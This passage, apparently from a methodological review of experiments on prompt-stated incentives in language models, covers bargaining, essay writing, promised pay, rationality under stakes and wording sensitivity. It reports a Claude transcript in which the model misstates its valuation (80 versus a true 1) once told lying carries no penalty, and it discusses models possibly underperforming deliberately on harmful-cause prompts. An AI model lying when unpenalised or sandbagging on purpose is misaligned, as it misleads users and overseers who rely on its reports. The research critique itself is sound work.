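The zero-penalty prompt may have encouraged lying. In a published transcript at that level, Claude observes that "there's no mechanical incentive to report truthfully" and then states a valuation of 80 when its true valuation is 1. A prompt that never mentioned penalties would not have led to that thought. The slope therefore measures the difference between telling Claude that lying carries no penalty and telling it that lying carries one, which may be larger than the difference between not mentioning penalties and stating one.

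Wording still probably doesn't explain the whole effect. In the invented coding experiment, wording alone typically produced a slope of about 6 points. The average slope in Bargaining was 25 points, and the levels shared a template. Even if another template halved the effect, as a change of wording did in *AfriSyCo*, it would still be large.

Two of the six models that produced these results may be older than their labels suggest. The list of technical identifiers gives "gpt-5" for the model labelled GPT-5.5 and "deepseek-v3.2" for the one labelled DeepSeek V4 Pro.

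### Do only binding incentives work?

Zaman and colleagues conclude more broadly that incentives work when they are built into the task and are "inert" when the prompt merely states them. They class Bargaining and Committee as binding (slopes of 0.250 and 0.181) and the other four tasks as verbal (slopes from 0.010 to 0.079).

This division depends on Committee, which the paper classifies in two ways. The main text calls its incentive binding because the candidates win or lose a competition. The appendix lists it as verbal and describes Bargaining as the only task whose incentive enters the payoffs. The appendix's classification is more convincing, because the moderate incentive in Committee is a promise of points if the model's candidate ranks near the top, much like the promise of points for a sale in Sales. If Committee's incentive is verbal, then a verbal incentive produced the second-largest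 slope, and only one task had a binding incentive.

The comparison also goes against the paper's warning that slope sizes are not directly comparable across tasks. Committee measures a gap between ratings on a 20-point scale, while Sales measures the share of answers that are false or misleading. Comparing the incentive with the other factors in the same task avoids both this problem and the division. By that measure, the incentive was about as influential in Village Commons as in Committee, and more influential in Inbox Triage than in either.

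Zaman and colleagues planned Inbox Triage as a test of the claim. Before running it, they predicted an average incentive slope below 0.10, and the result was 0.079. But four models had slopes of 0.042 or less, while two had slopes near 0.2. For Grok 4, the incentive slope (0.187) was larger than the slope for framing (0.166), which involved explicit instructions about honesty, so the verbal incentive is hard to describe as inert. Some of the response may be due to the high-incentive prompt's warning about messages on the sensitive topic.

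The positive control was weak in Debate and Sales, so the flat slopes there provide little evidence about incentives. The researchers had predicted that permission to manipulate would at least double the rate of manipulation seen under prohibition, but it did not in either task.

Bargaining differs from the other tasks both in whether its incentive is binding and in what the incentive targets. The bargaining incentive punishes lying directly, while the others reward success, which a model can sometimes achieve honestly. A fairer test would keep the bargaining game and compare two penalties of 80, one subtracted from the payoff and the other only from a performance rating that doesn't affect the game.

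The paraphrase check doesn't resolve these questions, because it reworded only the framing instructions. Across three versions, the framing slopes were 0.095, 0.092 and 0.078 in Bargaining and 0.034, 0.031 and 0.029 in Sales. The incentive slope in Bargaining exceeded all three framing slopes, but it came from the original experiment, which used a single wording.

### Outcomes that models say they prefer

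Zhou and Ackerman tested verbal incentives with much tighter control over the prompt. They first had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies, and ranked the outcomes for each model based on its choices. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing.

Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. In each pair of otherwise identical prompts, one promised an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other promised one from the bottom third. Three judge models compared the two texts, in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes. The table shows the share of wins, excluding ties, with 95% intervals.

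| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) |
| Strong appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) |

The preferred outcome produced no significant advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the appeal for effort produced one in 25. Replacing "skilled" with "world-class" improved the writing more than replacing a disliked outcome with a preferred one. If only the high-stakes prompt had contained such a word, the wording could have created an apparent incentive effect of 11 points.

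This experiment is also less vulnerable to odd wording than most because it used many different outcomes. It had 8,400 pairs, with 75 for every combination of model, task and type of outcome, so the wording of any one outcome could not determine the result. However, the sentence that introduced the outcome hardly changed, and its position may have weakened the incentive. The descriptions of the outcome and the task were followed by an instruction not to mention the sponsor and, in most tasks, to focus solely on the topic, which a model could take as advice to ignore the outcome. The appeal for effort came after that instruction, at the end of the prompt, where it may have had more influence.

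The judges declared ties in 4,535 of the pairs. Excluding ties makes any preference between the two versions look larger, so the exclusion doesn't explain the null result. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either.

The win rate showed no reliable trend with the strength of the preference. Zhou and Ackerman divided the pairs into ten groups by the gap in preference, and the group with the largest gap had the highest win rate, at 57.3%. If each group contained about 390 pairs, sampling noise alone would typically put the highest of the ten at around 55%. The excess is small, but an effect that appears only at very large gaps would produce this pattern. A new experiment could test for such an effect by using only the most extreme outcomes.

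Promising a harmful outcome can change how well a model writes. The researchers chose causes that models had probably been trained to oppose, and removed refusals before the comparison. The remaining essays were about 15 words shorter than those written with no cause in the prompt, and the incident reports were about 25 words shorter. The models may have underperformed deliberately, since worse writing makes the harmful cause less likely to receive money, or they may have been reacting to disturbing text in general. A placebo prompt in which the sponsor funds the harmful cause whichever essay wins would help separate these explanations. If the writing is just as poor, the model isn't responding to the incentive.

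### Promised pay

In *Artificial Effort*, promising the model $0.50 for each correct answer raised average accuracy by only half a percentage point over a prompt that said there was no payment. The eight short tasks included addition, Sudoku and copying distorted text. When the prompt told the model that it was a human participant, accuracy was 68.6% with or without pay. With a bare prompt that mentioned neither pay nor a human, accuracy was 68.5%.

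Each condition had 3,680 runs, so the half-point difference has a margin of error of about 2 points from sampling noise. That rules out a large average benefit from this promise to these models on these tasks. The regression tables contain several impossible p-values above 1, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. The estimated difference between pay and no pay is 0.045 in log-odds with a standard error of 0.070, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.5.

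The experiment tested one sum of money in one wording and had no positive control. Some tasks left little or no room for improvement. Every model scored 100% on addition, and the average was 97.6% on finding two numbers that add up to 10. The averages were only 25.0% on Sudoku and 27.2% on counting zeros, and extra effort may not help a model that can't read the grid.

*Artificial Effort* explains the null result by arguing that language models always work at their maximum and so have no effort to adjust. Zhou and Ackerman's results with appeals for effort contradict this, at least for writing. So do the results of *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026), which added short prefixes to a wide range of tasks for five models. One prefix stated that the task was probably too difficult and there was no point in trying hard, and another described the work as meaningless.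 Both consistently reduced the effort and performance that a judge model perceived.

Encouraging prefixes, including one that promised a $1,000 reward, improved performance for some combinations of model and prefix but not for others.

The neutral condition in this study had no prefix, so every comparison mixed the effect of the prefix's content with the effect of adding a sentence. The discouraging prefix also came close to an instruction, since it told the model that trying hard was pointless. A neutral sentence of the same length would have been a better control, and testing several wordings of the $1,000 promise would have shown whether the mixed effects came from the money or the phrasing.

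The reward had a clearer effect on which task the models chose. When Nahum and colleagues offered two tasks and promised money for one, the models became much more likely to choose that task. A threat of punishment had a similar effect. These results are compatible with those of Zhou and Ackerman, whose models also made consistent choices between outcomes but didn't write better for the ones they preferred.

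Misbehaviour such as editing a test file or hiding an email is a choice between actions, so finding that rewards don't improve the quality of essays or sums is weak evidence that they won't affect cheating. The choices in these studies were open and harmless, though, and a model trained to be honest may respond differently to a chance to cheat.

### Rationality scores that fall as stakes rise

Wang and colleagues report an apparently clear dose-response. Their models made 25 decisions in a row about how to divide 100 points. In one version, the models split the points between two investments, only one of which would pay out. In the other, they split the points with another player. The dollar value of a point changed from one decision to the next.

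The researchers scored each series of decisions from 0 to 1 for economic rationality. A score of 1 means that all the choices could have come from someone with consistent preferences, whatever those preferences were. When the researchers multiplied the dollar values by 10, 100 and 1,000, the scores of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, fell at every step. The last two rows of the table show the results of changing only the format, at the original stakes.

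| Condition | Investing | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Original stakes | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| 10 times the stakes | 0.932 | 0.991 |
| 100 times the stakes | 0.899 | 0.968 |
| 1,000 times the stakes | 0.802 | 0.935 |
| Original stakes, multiple choice | 0.902 | 0.916 |
| Original stakes, all 25 questions in one prompt | 0.739 | 0.889 |

This design is strong in many respects, with four levels, a shared template and 100 series of decisions at each level. The scores fell in the same order in both versions of the task, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the size of the drop.

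Raising the stakes also changed the numerals in the prompt. A return of 0.8 dollars per point becomes 800 dollars at the highest level, which changes the number of digits and removes the decimal point. The prompt also contains a worked example with returns of 0.8 and 0.2 dollars, which the experimenters apparently left unchanged, so the example would resemble the real question less as the stakes rose. A small model might make more errors because of that mismatch alone.

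Two further results favour this explanation. First, removing the payment rule had no substantial effect on Qwen's scores, though it probably should have if the size of the payment mattered so much. Second, putting all 25 questions into one prompt lowered the scores more than multiplying the stakes by 1,000 did, although it gave the model no new incentive. Qwen's consistency therefore seems easy to disrupt. Han and colleagues saw a similar sensitivity in newer models when they rescaled the penalties in the prisoner's dilemma.

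Neither result proves that the numerals caused the decline, since very large sums could affect a model that ignores small ones. It would help to rescale the worked example along with the question, and to state the original returns in cents, which makes the numerals larger without changing the stakes.

### Praise for caution and praise for competence

Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, reported that the accuracy of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B depends on what the prompt praises. They gave the model the same arithmetic and calendar problems with two prompts, one praising caution (expressing doubt when uncertain) and the other praising competence (concise, confident answers). With reasoning set to high, accuracy was 0.792 with the caution prompt and 0.667 with the competence prompt.

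The model got 19 of 24 runs right in one condition and 16 of 24 in the other, a difference of three answers, or 12.5 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −12 to 37 points, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of 0.52. With reasoning set to medium, accuracy was 0.625 in both conditions.

Another comparison in the same paper produced the same gap without any incentive. Ahmed and colleagues gave the model similar problems under either a casual English heading or a formal Urdu one that requested step-by-step reasoning. At high reasoning, the scores were again 0.792 and 0.667.

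The researchers fixed the random seed, so repeating a run gives the same random draw. This helps with checking the work, but it doesn't remove sampling noise, because a different seed could have produced a different count.

The change in how often the model hedged is more plausible. At each reasoning setting, it hedged in three or four of the 24 answers when the prompt praised caution, but in only one when the prompt praised competence. It also gave four confident wrong answers under the caution prompt, compared with eight under the competence prompt. These numbers are still small, and the result may reflect obedience more than motivation, because a prompt that rewards the model for expressing doubt comes close to asking for it. Any increase in hedging also automatically reduces the number of wrong answers that count as confident.

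### A benchmark that measures wording noise

Incentive experiments generally neglect rewording, but *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, November 2026) is the exception. A model chose between a guaranteed amount, from 5 to 15 tokens, and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The researchers presented each guaranteed amount 50 times and estimated the amount at which the model found the two options equally attractive. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should switch to the guaranteed amount at about 10 tokens.

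The sure amount is a binding incentive with eleven levels. The choice also provides a positive control, because almost any model that wants more tokens should switch somewhere in this range. To measure the effect of wording, the researchers wrote 37 versions of the prompt that kept its information and 31 with an added sentence that should not matter, such as a note that a financial adviser would review the answer. They also changed the order of the options, the response format and whether the eleven amounts appeared together.

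For GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the switching point moved by less than 0.01 tokens across the middle 80% of either set of rewordings. For Claude Opus 5, it moved by 0.86 tokens across the 37 versions with the same information and by 0.95 when the order of the options changed. Showing the amounts together instead of separately moved it by 1.46. Claude was the least stable of the four because the figures measure spread, though the paper at one point calls it the most stable.

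Some of Claude's variation may be sampling noise. For a normal distribution, a range of 0.86 over the middle 80% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.34 tokens, and the standard deviation for repeats of the same prompt was 0.31. If both describe estimates based on the same number of runs, most of the variation attributed to wording would have appeared without any rewording. The range can also understate the effect of wording, because leaving out the most extreme fifth of the versions can hide a prompt that produces a brittle response.

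These results are evidence that some current models are not highly sensitive to phrasing. Earlier OpenAI models were less stable and more cautious, with GPT-4.1 switching at 7.57 tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steadier because they more often calculate each option's expected payoff and choose the larger. Malenfant similarly found that GPT-5.6 Sol, playing a different game, switched almost exactly where the game's payoffs predicted.

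It would be risky to assume the same stability for verbal incentives. A model can calculate the answer to a gamble with stated odds, and the calculation is the same for every paraphrase, but a sentence such as "this release is very important" offers nothing to calculate. The researchers also caution that choices between gambles may not predict how an agent behaves when it could cheat or evade oversight. Their method would still transfer easily. An experimenter could write 37 versions of the penalty in Bargaining and measure how far the threshold moves.

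### Which controls the experiments have

The criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* about missing control conditions partly applies to these experiments. Zaman et al. and Zhou and Ackerman both had positive controls, and *Artificial Effort* had a bare prompt. None of the three included a placebo in which the same reward or outcome appears but doesn't depend on what the model does.

In Bargaining, for example, the rules could subtract 80 from the payoff whether or not the agent lies. The number and the word "penalty" would stay in the prompt, but the agent could no longer avoid the penalty by being honest. If the agent still lied less, the threatening language would be the more likely cause.

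Strict controls can also make an incentive too weak to affect a model's behavior. Zhou and Ackerman's prompts described the outcome in a single line, which is ideal for comparing prompts but may be easy for a model to overlook. Järviniemi and colleagues raised the same concern about their own results. A longer, more vivid description of the incentive can still be properly controlled if the control text is equally long and vivid.

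The table compares the experiments. "Wordings" is the number of ways in which each one phrased the incentive at a given level.

| Experiment | Incentive levels | Sample | Shared template | Positive control | Trend test | Wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaman and colleagues, Bargaining | 3 | 300 runs per model and level | Yes | Permission to lie | Slope | 1 |
| Zaman and colleagues, other tasks | 3 | 30 to 230 runs per model and level | No | Permission, weak in some tasks | Slope | 1 |
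| Zhou and Ackerman | 2, plus a preference scale | 300 pairs per model and task | Yes | Appeal for effort | Yes | 1, with many outcomes |
| *Artificial Effort* | No pay and $0.50 | 160 runs per model and condition | All but one sentence | None | No | 1 |
| Nahum and colleagues | No prefix and $1,000 | 5 models, 10 prefixes | No | Discouraging prefixes | No | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen | 4 | 100 series of 25 decisions per level | Yes | None | Pairs of levels | 1 |
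| Ahmed and colleagues | 2 opposing kinds of praise | 24 runs per condition | No | None | No | 1 |
| Mikaelson and colleagues, gambles | 11 | 50 runs per amount | Yes | Built in | Switching point | 68 variants |
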